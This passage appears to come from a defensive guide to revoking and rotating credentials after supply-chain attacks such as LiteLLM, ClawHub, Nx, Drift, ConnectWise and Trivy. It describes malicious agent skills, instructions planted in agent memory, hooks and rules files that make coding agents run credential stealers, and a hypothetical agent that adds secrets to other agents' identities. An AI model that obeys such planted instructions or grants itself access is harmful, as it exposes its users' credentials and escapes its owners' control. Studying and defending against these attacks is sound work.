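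Narrow permissions shorten these lists. If the GitHub token covered only one repository that held no secrets, the first list would fall from 12 to seven, because the deployment key, the bot's token and everything they lead to would drop out. If the cloud login also couldn't read the store of secrets, and the agent read bug reports from a separate mailbox that no account uses for password resets, only the original four would remain.

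A narrow token limits the damage from a malicious component only if the component can't also reach a broader credential. A developer may give the agent a token for one repository and keep a personal token for all 40 repositories in another file on the same laptop. A malicious package can read both files, so all 40 repositories are exposed. The narrow token would still limit the damage if a remote server or a supplier leaked it.

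Access logs can sometimes shorten the search. For example, if GitHub's log covers the whole exposure window and shows that nobody used the token, the developer doesn't need to search the 40 repositories it could access. But a full search takes hours, so the developer should revoke the first four credentials before starting.

### The order of work

For malware on a laptop, the steps depend on one another:

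1. Isolate the machine. Disconnect it from the network and stop the agent and its sub-agents, but keep the disk as evidence. This prevents the malware from sending out new credentials as they arrive.
2. Remove the component, and block the bad version so that an automatic update or a colleague's script can't reinstall it. At Nx, an infected contributor's machine ran the package installer again about 50 minutes after the first infection, and the malware ran a second time.
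3. Move to a clean device. The Nx extension installed a backdoor that survived restarts, so removing the extension did not make the laptop safe. Rebuilding the machine can wait, as long as nobody signs in to anything from it.
4. Revoke every credential on the list, along with the sessions and tokens obtained from them.
5. Issue new credentials, and put them only on machines known to be clean.
6. Check the logs of each service from the moment the component first ran, especially for credentials that someone added. Then check the agent's saved memory, its installed skills and its list of MCP servers.

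The agent should stay off until the last step is complete. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* warns that an agent's persistent memory allows delayed attacks. A skill could save an instruction that takes effect weeks later, when the agent has new credentials and the skill is gone.

Steps 1 to 3 shouldn't delay step 4 for long, since isolating the laptop doesn't disable the copies the thief already has. If two people are available, one can revoke the credentials from a clean device while the other deals with the laptop.

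Steps 4 and 5 should also stay separate. Suppose that revoking a credential takes two minutes and replacing it takes 15. If the developer revokes and replaces 12 credentials one at a time, the last one stops working after 189 minutes. If the developer revokes all 12 before replacing any, the last one stops working after 24 minutes. As in any emergency rotation, a credential that keeps an essential service running may have to stay active until its replacement is ready.

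When a supplier loses credentials, the customer first cuts off the supplier's access, because there is no machine to isolate, and then searches everything that access could reach.

### Five cases compared

Each victim remains exposed until they revoke the stolen credentials, even if the malicious component was available for download only briefly. The length of time it is available determines how many people install it.

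| Case | Time available to the thief | Who could revoke | What was replaced, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | From installation until each user revoked | Users, at each service | LiteLLM's publishing credentials, within about five hours; users' keys unknown |
| ClawHub skills, early 2026 | From installation until each user revoked | Users, at each service | Unknown |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Almost seven days with the contributor's access; users' windows varied | Nx for the contributor's access, users for their own | Nx cut off the contributor 82 minutes after noticing, and began replacing tokens after six hours |
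| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | 12 days from first known use | Salesloft and Salesforce for the tokens, customers for secrets in their data | All of Drift's Salesforce tokens revoked on August 20 |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | About 49 hours from the start of the main sweep | ConnectWise; customers could disable the application | Connections cut on October 17, new credentials in place by October 28 |

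### LiteLLM

Attackers published the first malicious release of LiteLLM on March 24, 2026, at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that the project's build system used. The malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords.

Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious LiteLLM releases. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check which version they received. The latest of these times is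 the safest cutoff, because an unnecessary check takes minutes, while a missed infection could expose every key on the machine.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM because it came with other software, such as agent frameworks and MCP servers, so the check has to cover what those installed. Users of the official container image were not affected because the image specifies exact versions of its components, so it did not pick up the new release.

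Integrity360 reports that LiteLLM's maintainers had recovered their accounts and rotated their keys by 15:27 UTC, less than five hours after the first malicious release. This protected later releases from the same thief, but users still had to revoke their own keys because the maintainers could not do it for them.

### ClawHub

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how attackers registered as developers and uploaded malicious skills in bulk. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports at least 14 uploaded between January 27 and 29, 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* counts 386 malicious skills in total, and other counts range from about 230 to 341, but these figures don't measure how many victims there were.

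Most of the attack happened outside the agent. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), the skills' documentation contained instructions to install a companion program called "AuthTool", which fetched password-stealing malware. The malware's targets included API keys, SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the macOS Keychain. A user who replaced only the keys given to OpenClaw would have missed most of these.

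Which credentials to rotate depends on what the malicious skill did. eSecurity Planet's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* reports that some skills copied the agent's credentials from its configuration files, while others worked as advertised but contained a backdoor that opened during normal use. If the skill only copied credentials from the configuration files, the credentials in those files may be a sufficient starting list. The backdoor lets an intruder run any command, so anyone affected by it should assume that everything on the machine leaked.

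ClawHub could remove a skill from the registry, but it couldn't revoke an OpenAI or SSH key. ThaiCERT notes that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review all the submissions. Someone who installed a malicious skill on January 27 and learned of the problem from ThaiCERT's February 4 notice would already have been exposed for eight days.

### Nx Console

The Nx case involved two thefts a week apart, and the first made the second possible. On May 11, 2026, a contributor to Nx installed the packages for an unrelated project. One of them was a malicious version, published 77 minutes earlier, of a package from TanStack, a family of web-development tools. The malware found the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds.

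News of the TanStack compromise came out three and a half hours later. Nx's staff checked their own repositories, found them clear and didn't realise that the company was affected. The malicious package had run in a project outside the company, on a machine that held a credential for Nx. If staff had asked every contributor what had run on their machines, Nx could have revoked the token on May 12. That would probably have prevented the second theft, although the intruder had already had a few hours to set up other access.

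On May 18 the attacker published the malicious extension under the contributor's name. It was on Microsoft's marketplace for about 17 minutes, according to the postmortem's timeline. Hsu gives a figure of eleven minutes, but that counts from the automatic email that alerted a maintainer, six minutes after the upload registered. On Open VSX, a second marketplace, the extension stayed up for 36 minutes because nobody at Nx thought to check there until later.

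Even a release this short may have reached many machines, because editors update extensions automatically. Microsoft counted 28 installations and Open VSX 41 downloads, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. One user can activate an extension several times, and Microsoft's count may leave out updates. Nx sensibly told everyone who had automatic updates on during those minutes to assume their machine was compromised, without waiting to settle the number.

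One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee, and its infection led to the theft of internal repositories. GitHub detected the intrusion the next day. Voss (2026) reports that GitHub isolated the device, removed the extension and rotated credentials within hours of detection. This is much the same order as the steps above.

Nx has since forbidden its developers to use GitHub's command-line program directly. A password manager now supplies the token for each command, so no copy stays in a file. This leaves malware one fewer credential to steal, but only while the password manager is locked, because the malicious extension also collected the contents of any 1Password session that was open when it ran.

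### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to export data from more than 700 organisations.

Google's threat researchers reported that month that the activity took place between August 8 and 18. They also found that the thief searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Defenders have to do the same search, and the thief had a head start of up to 12 days.

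On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This ended the thief's access to hundreds of customers' Salesforce accounts without the customers having to do anything, which would have been impossible in the LiteLLM case. But the revocation covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. Google later found that the thief had also used Drift's tokens to read a few companies' email, and on August 28 it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

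The bulk revocation couldn't invalidate the secrets in the exported records either. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of any. Customers had also pasted their own credentials into some cases, so Cloudflare had to ask them to replace those. A full list of credentials to rotate can therefore include some that belong to people who had never heard of the supplier.

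### ConnectWise

In October 2026 an attacker used a stolen credential belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which copies companies' Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack, carried out with the ARTEX framework, to Storm-0940, the company's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state.

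Drift had held a separate token for each customer. ConnectWise used a single credential to sign in as its backup application to every customer that had approved the application (Zorz, 2026, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*). The credential was in ConnectWise's own tenant, its section of Microsoft's cloud. According to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), nothing a customer did could have produced it. Customers couldn't rotate the credential either, but they could disable the application in their own tenants.

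The main sweep ran on October 15 from 06:13 to 08:34 UTC. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants. By November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a much higher total. Rojas (2026), in *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants*, says Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 counts targets, not breaches, but the FBI's alert described the same number of environments as accessible. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, notes that Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group had compromised.

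ConnectWise says it identified the issue on October 14, but it didn't disable seven application identities until October 17 at 07:00 UTC, according to The Hacker News' *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026). Disabling them on the first day would have blocked the main sweep. It isn't public how much ConnectWise knew by then, and disabling the identities was disruptive because it stopped customers' backups. Still, the sweep took the intruder only about two hours and 20 minutes.

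ConnectWise warned that access tokens issued before the shutdown might still work until they expired. In some tenants the intruder's agents had also changed the credentials of other applications, and ConnectWise couldn't undo those changes from outside. In one tenant that Huntress examined, a ConnectWise application made itself an administrator and added new secrets to two other applications in about five minutes. Huntress hasn't established that the same intruder was responsible. Customers have to look for added secrets themselves, and IntelFusions suggests starting with security and management tools.

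They also have to trace what the application could read, which included mailboxes, files and Teams messages. Huntress reviewed only one audit log in detail and found no sign in it that anyone had opened mail or files. A customer whose log is just as complete and shows no such access could reasonably decide not to rotate the passwords stored in its mailboxes. The log can't show whether anyone read the directory of users and groups, because Microsoft doesn't record those reads.

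Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reports that ConnectWise rotated all its service keys and issued new credentials for its applications. The backup service returned on October 28, after an 11-day outage that affected more than 2,300 of the IT firms that resell ConnectWise's products. Microsoft took a couple of extra days to register the replacement application because it wanted to be sure that ConnectWise wasn't an impostor. Each customer then had to approve the new application.

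## Why do some rotations leave the intruder with access?

A team can replace every credential on its list, confirm that the old ones no longer work, and still have an intruder in its systems. The intruder may have copied a replacement as it arrived, or may hold a credential that isn't on the list.

### The Trivy compromise

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that many software projects run automatically in their build systems. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured build workflow in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged access token. The lead maintainer's timeline, reproduced in Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, dates the first misuse to 12:01 UTC on February 27. The maintainers disclosed the theft on March 1 and rotated credentials, but the intruder returned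 18 days later.

The sequence below combines Aqua's account with Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), an independent timeline. "Aqua-bot" is the project's service account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19, 17:43 | The intruder starts publishing a malicious Trivy release and redirects the version labels of two build components to code that steals credentials |
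| March 19, 20:38 | Aqua identifies the attack and removes the malicious files |
| March 19, 21:31–21:36 | The intruder, acting as aqua-bot, adds workflows to three other repositories to collect their secrets |
| March 20, 03:26 | The intruder points the "latest" label on Docker Hub, a public registry of container images, at malicious content again |
| March 22, about 16:00 | Two more malicious versions appear on Docker Hub |
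| March 22, about 21:40 | Aqua's internal repositories appear in public |

Aqua says the attack was contained at 20:38 on March 19, but the intruder was still using aqua-bot almost an hour later. The stolen credentials also led to damage in other projects, probably including the malicious LiteLLM release of March 24.

The Trivy project's security advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), attributes the compromise to a rotation that "was not atomic (not all credentials were revoked simultaneously)". An atomic operation happens completely or not at all, so nobody can act on a half-finished state. Trivy's rotation took a few days, and during that time some old credentials still worked while new ones were already in place.

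The advisory suggests that the attacker "could have" used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets, and that this "could have" preserved the access needed for the March 19 attack. Aqua's investigation found that the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the intruder kept access through credentials that were still valid. Those might have been old credentials that the team missed or new ones that the intruder copied. Wiz's *Trivy supply chain attack* attributes the March attack to unrotated credentials, which favours the first explanation.

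Outside evidence complicates both explanations. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) first reported that aqua-bot's token had never been rotated, then corrected this. A scheduled job that used the token failed six times in a row starting on February 28 and worked again on March 1, which is consistent with someone revoking the token and later installing a new one. If the old token no longer worked, the intruder needed another way to act as aqua-bot in March, and could have gained one by copying the new token during the rotation. But ramimac.me raises the possibility that the intruder got in by some other route on March 19 and only then collected aqua-bot's credentials, from the builds that the malicious release triggered.

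A commit in aqua-bot's name dated March 16 is weak evidence of earlier access, since this intruder forged names and dates on other commits. Robert notes that Aqua hasn't disclosed how many credentials the team left unrotated, which ones, or why. Without those details, the theft of new secrets during the rotation remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

The Docker Hub images of March 22 were published with separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, according to the advisory. Proulx lists a Docker Hub token among the secrets exposed to the malicious build on March 19, so the intruder may have obtained it there. In that case, a perfect rotation on March 1 would have prevented the later theft, but by March 20 the Docker Hub credentials needed a separate emergency rotation.

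### The condition for a safe order

The advisory's explanation suggests a general condition that no new credential may be stored where an intruder can read it using a compromised credential that is still valid. Otherwise, the new credential is compromised too, and revoking the old one afterwards doesn't help.

Suppose a thief has stolen a bot token that can read a team's secret store, and the store contains a key for publishing software. The thief has already copied the publishing key, so the team must replace both. The order decides whether the thief keeps access:

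| Time | Publishing key first | Bot token first |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The team stores a new publishing key and disables the old one | The team revokes the bot token |
| 10:10 | The thief reads the new publishing key with the bot token | The thief tries to read the store and fails |
| 10:20 | The team revokes and replaces the bot token | The team replaces the publishing key and disables the old one |
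| Result | The thief can publish with the new key | The thief has no working credential |

In both columns, the two old credentials fail every test by 10:20. A team that checks only those would consider both rotations successful.

"Read" has to include indirect access. Someone with a token that allows editing a build workflow can make the next build send out its secrets, as the intruder's workflows on March 19 were designed to do. Someone with a credential that allows creating other credentials or taking on a more powerful role can also get at new secrets. Access tokens and cloud sessions obtained with a stolen credential also count as compromised, and a revoked key counts as valid until the service refuses it.

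The condition also limits when ordinary two-key rotation is safe, because the old and new credentials both work for a time. If the bot token gives read access to the place where its replacement will be stored, a thief can use the old token to read the new one during the overlap. Revoking the old token last is therefore unsafe in that case, even when an outage would be expensive.

### Revoking everything at once

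Docker draws the same lesson from Trivy and advises revoking all credentials simultaneously before issuing any replacements. This satisfies the condition because no compromised credential still works when the first new one is issued. It also works when the team doesn't know which credential can read which store, as is usually the case during an intrusion.

The drawback is an outage of everything that used the credentials. Proulx counted at least 33 workflows that used a single token, aqua-bot's. The job whose failures revealed that token's rotation was down for about 36 hours.

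Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes a response close to Docker's advice. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, confirmed an intrusion into its GitHub repositories at 17:39 UTC on May 16, 2026. It had suspended all its GitHub applications by 21:10, and by 23:23 the next day it had rotated or suspended every other credential the intruder might have reached. The company then froze non-critical code changes for more than eight days before it began restoring services. Staff audited 280 GitHub applications and scanned 1,200 repositories during the response. They spent most of that time checking for tampering, which they would have had to do whatever order the company had chosen.

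Even a determined company took three and a half hours to suspend one class of credential, so "at once" means within a short period during which nobody issues replacements. Suspending credentials works well for this because it is quick and reversible.

If a complete stop would do too much harm, revoking in dependency order comes close:

1. For each compromised credential, list the places it can read or change and the credentials it can create.
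2. Revoke those that can read secret stores, edit build workflows or create credentials, and end their sessions.
3. Replace the remaining credentials one at a time, starting with those that would do the most damage.

If an intruder can use either of two credentials to get the other's replacement, the team must revoke both before replacing either. Suppose the publishing key in the example could also edit the workflow that receives the new bot token. Whichever credential the team replaced first, the intruder could use the other to steal the replacement.

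Dependency order protects the new credentials, but the thief can keep using each old one until the team reaches it. A team might leave a payment key active for an hour because stopping payments is expensive, but it should disable a key that can delete backups right away. The method also fails if the list in step 1 is incomplete. A team that doubts its list can put every replacement in a new secret store that none of the old credentials can open.

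Revoking a stolen token can set off destructive malware. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a program left by the Mini Shai-Hulud attack that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked, and deleted the developer's home directory if it didn't. Shutting down the infected machine before revoking the token prevents the deletion and takes minutes. If nobody can reach the machine, revoking anyway is usually the better choice for a powerful token, since the developer may have a backup of the files but can't retrieve data from a thief.

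### Credentials that the team missed

On October 18, 2023, an intruder at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed four out of thousands. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff did not rotate the credentials for one access token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed nobody used them.

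The intruder began trying credentials on November 14. Attempts to enter Cloudflare's Okta account and customer dashboard failed, but by the next day the intruder had used the missed token and one of the service accounts to enter the company's internal wiki and bug tracker. The intruder then viewed 120 code repositories and made archive copies of 76. Cloudflare removed the intruder on November 24 and found no effect on customer data. It then replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, work that took priority for over a month.

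A team that believes a credential is unused has good reason to revoke it first. Revoking it breaks something only if a program still depends on it, and the team can then identify that program from the failure.

An organization rotating thousands of credentials should also expect to miss a few. If each of 3,000 credentials independently has a 0.1% chance of being overlooked, the chance of rotating all of them is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

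Malware from the TanStack compromise, which also reached Nx, ran on Grafana Labs' build machines on May 11. The company rotated the credentials it thought had leaked but missed one. Grafana Labs explained in an earlier update that staff had wrongly judged one GitHub workflow to be unaffected. On May 14, an intruder used the missed credential to start copying the company's repositories, which Grafana Labs learned from a ransom demand.

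Responders can find omissions like these by comparing the full list of credentials the intruder could have reached with a record of each revocation. Calling a credential "unused" or "unaffected" shouldn't be enough to leave its entry blank. Under this check, Grafana Labs would have had to either find evidence that the malware hadn't run in that workflow or replace the token.

Announcing that a rotation is complete can stop people from looking for credentials it missed. Robert concludes from the Trivy case that this false assurance makes a botched rotation worse than none. That probably goes too far, since each credential the team revokes leaves the intruder with one fewer.

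### Credentials that the intruder added

At Cloudflare, the intruder prepared for the loss of the stolen service account. On November 16 they used it to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. On November 22 they installed a remote-control program on the server. Cloudflare disabled the service account the next day, but staff took another 48 minutes to find the fake employee account. The last sign of the intruder came 18 hours after Cloudflare disabled the service account, and staff removed the remote-control program about an hour later.

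Rotating a credential does not remove other means of access that an intruder has added. Microsoft describes an intruder, Storm-2949, who tricked employees into approving password resets and then registered the intruder's own device as the second login factor. The intruder also created an administrator account on a virtual machine and tried to add credentials to an application's identity, which failed only because the stolen account lacked permission. Changing the employees' passwords would not have removed the registered device or the administrator account.

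Agents can add credentials to each other. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, those with a common purpose share a blueprint, and anyone who has a secret for the blueprint can sign in as any of its agents. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a hypothetical case in which a development agent with an excessive permission adds a secret to the production agents' blueprint. If the owner rotated only the development agent's credential, anyone with the new secret could still sign in as any of the production agents.

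The audit log shows the addition because it records the blueprint's secrets before and after each change. Graeber's next step is to search the sign-in log for the new secret's identifier to see whether anyone has used the secret. Then the owner deletes the secret, disables the agent that added it and removes the permission. The audit record did not include the source address or show that an agent had made the change, so the investigator had to match it with two other logs.

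The owner should list every key, account, login factor, application grant and administrator role created since the earliest possible time of compromise, and ask a named person to account for each one. At Cloudflare, a search that started from the November 23 alert would have missed the account the intruder had created a week earlier.

### Instructions left for the agent

An intruder who has lost every credential can get new ones if the agent still follows the intruder's instructions. These instructions can be stored in the agent's saved memory or in its settings as hooks, which are commands the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* warns that a malicious hook can remain after the developer removes the package that added it.

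The instructions may also be in shared code. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a worm that used one stolen GitHub token to add settings and rules files for four coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, to every repository its victim could change. Some of the files run a credential stealer as soon as someone opens the project. A developer could therefore rebuild the laptop, rotate every credential, and lose the new ones within seconds of downloading and opening an infected repository.

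In every repository the stolen token could write to, the developer checks for this by comparing the agent's settings, rules and hooks with copies from before the incident. Saved memory is harder to compare because it is ordinary text that changes all the time, so clearing it is safer than reading it. An isolated test run with credentials that grant no real access can reveal an instruction that acts immediately, but not one that waits for a particular date or task.

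### A leak that is still open

An intruder can also steal the replacement credential if the method used to steal the original still works. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* describes a hook that keeps rewriting the agent's list of MCP servers to capture each refreshed token.

A customer can't close a leak at its supplier. Cloudflare criticised Okta because an intruder still had access after another customer, BeyondTrust, reported a compromise on October 2, 2023. On October 18, the intruder used a token taken from Okta against Cloudflare. Any customer that had rotated its secrets on October 3 and sent Okta the new ones by the same route could have lost those too. Before giving a supplier new credentials, a customer should ask how the intruder got in and when the supplier closed that route, and it can test the answer with a decoy credential.

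### Checking that a rotation is complete

Rotation should start with an inventory taken from each service's own list of keys, accounts and grants, because the team's records will omit whatever the team forgot and whatever the intruder added.

Creation dates provide a simple test of whether a rotation is complete. If it is, every working credential that the intruder could have reached was created after the last compromised credential stopped working.

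| Created | What it may be | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident began | A credential that the team missed | Revoke it |
| Between the start of the incident and R | One that the intruder added, or a replacement that the intruder could read | Revoke it, and replace it if someone needs it |
| After R | A sound replacement, unless the leak is still open or the intruder has other access | Keep it and watch its use |

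In a rotation that lasts several days, as Trivy's did, many of the first replacements fall into the middle row. If nobody can show that the intruder couldn't reach them, the easiest fix is a second rotation after R. Trivy's maintainers eventually reset everything, and itaysk reports in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that no previously issued credential is still valid.

Checking dates would also have flagged a key that Proulx found on March 20. Trivy's private key for signing some of its packages dated from 2019, and the malicious build on March 19 had exposed it. However, some services don't record when a password was created, and an SSH key on a server is a line in a file with no creation date. For those, the team needs its own record of when it made the change. The team will also set R too early if it doesn't know about one of the compromised credentials.

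In a refusal test, the team checks the revocations by trying each old credential, as it does after a planned rotation, and investigates any that still work. Testing a sample isn't enough, because if four of 5,000 old credentials still work, a random sample of 100 has only about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. A script can test all 5,000 if the team kept the old values somewhere safe. Such a test would have exposed Cloudflare's four credentials before the intruder tried them, but it can't find a credential the intruder created or a replacement the intruder copied.

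Decoys can detect an intruder who can still read new secrets. A decoy is a credential that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries to use it. The team puts one beside the real replacements in the secret store, and others in the agent's configuration file and in any supplier's system that held the originals. Each decoy should be unique, so that an alarm shows which location is still exposed.

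An alarm is strong evidence that the intruder still has access, but silence is much weaker evidence that the access is gone. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the intruder can still read the store, and a 50% chance that such an intruder would try the decoy within a week. By the formula used earlier for clean logs, a quiet week lowers the probability of access only to 0.2 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or about 11%. Intruders may also wait longer than a week. The one at Cloudflare first tried the stolen credentials 27 days after the Okta theft, so decoys should stay in place for months.
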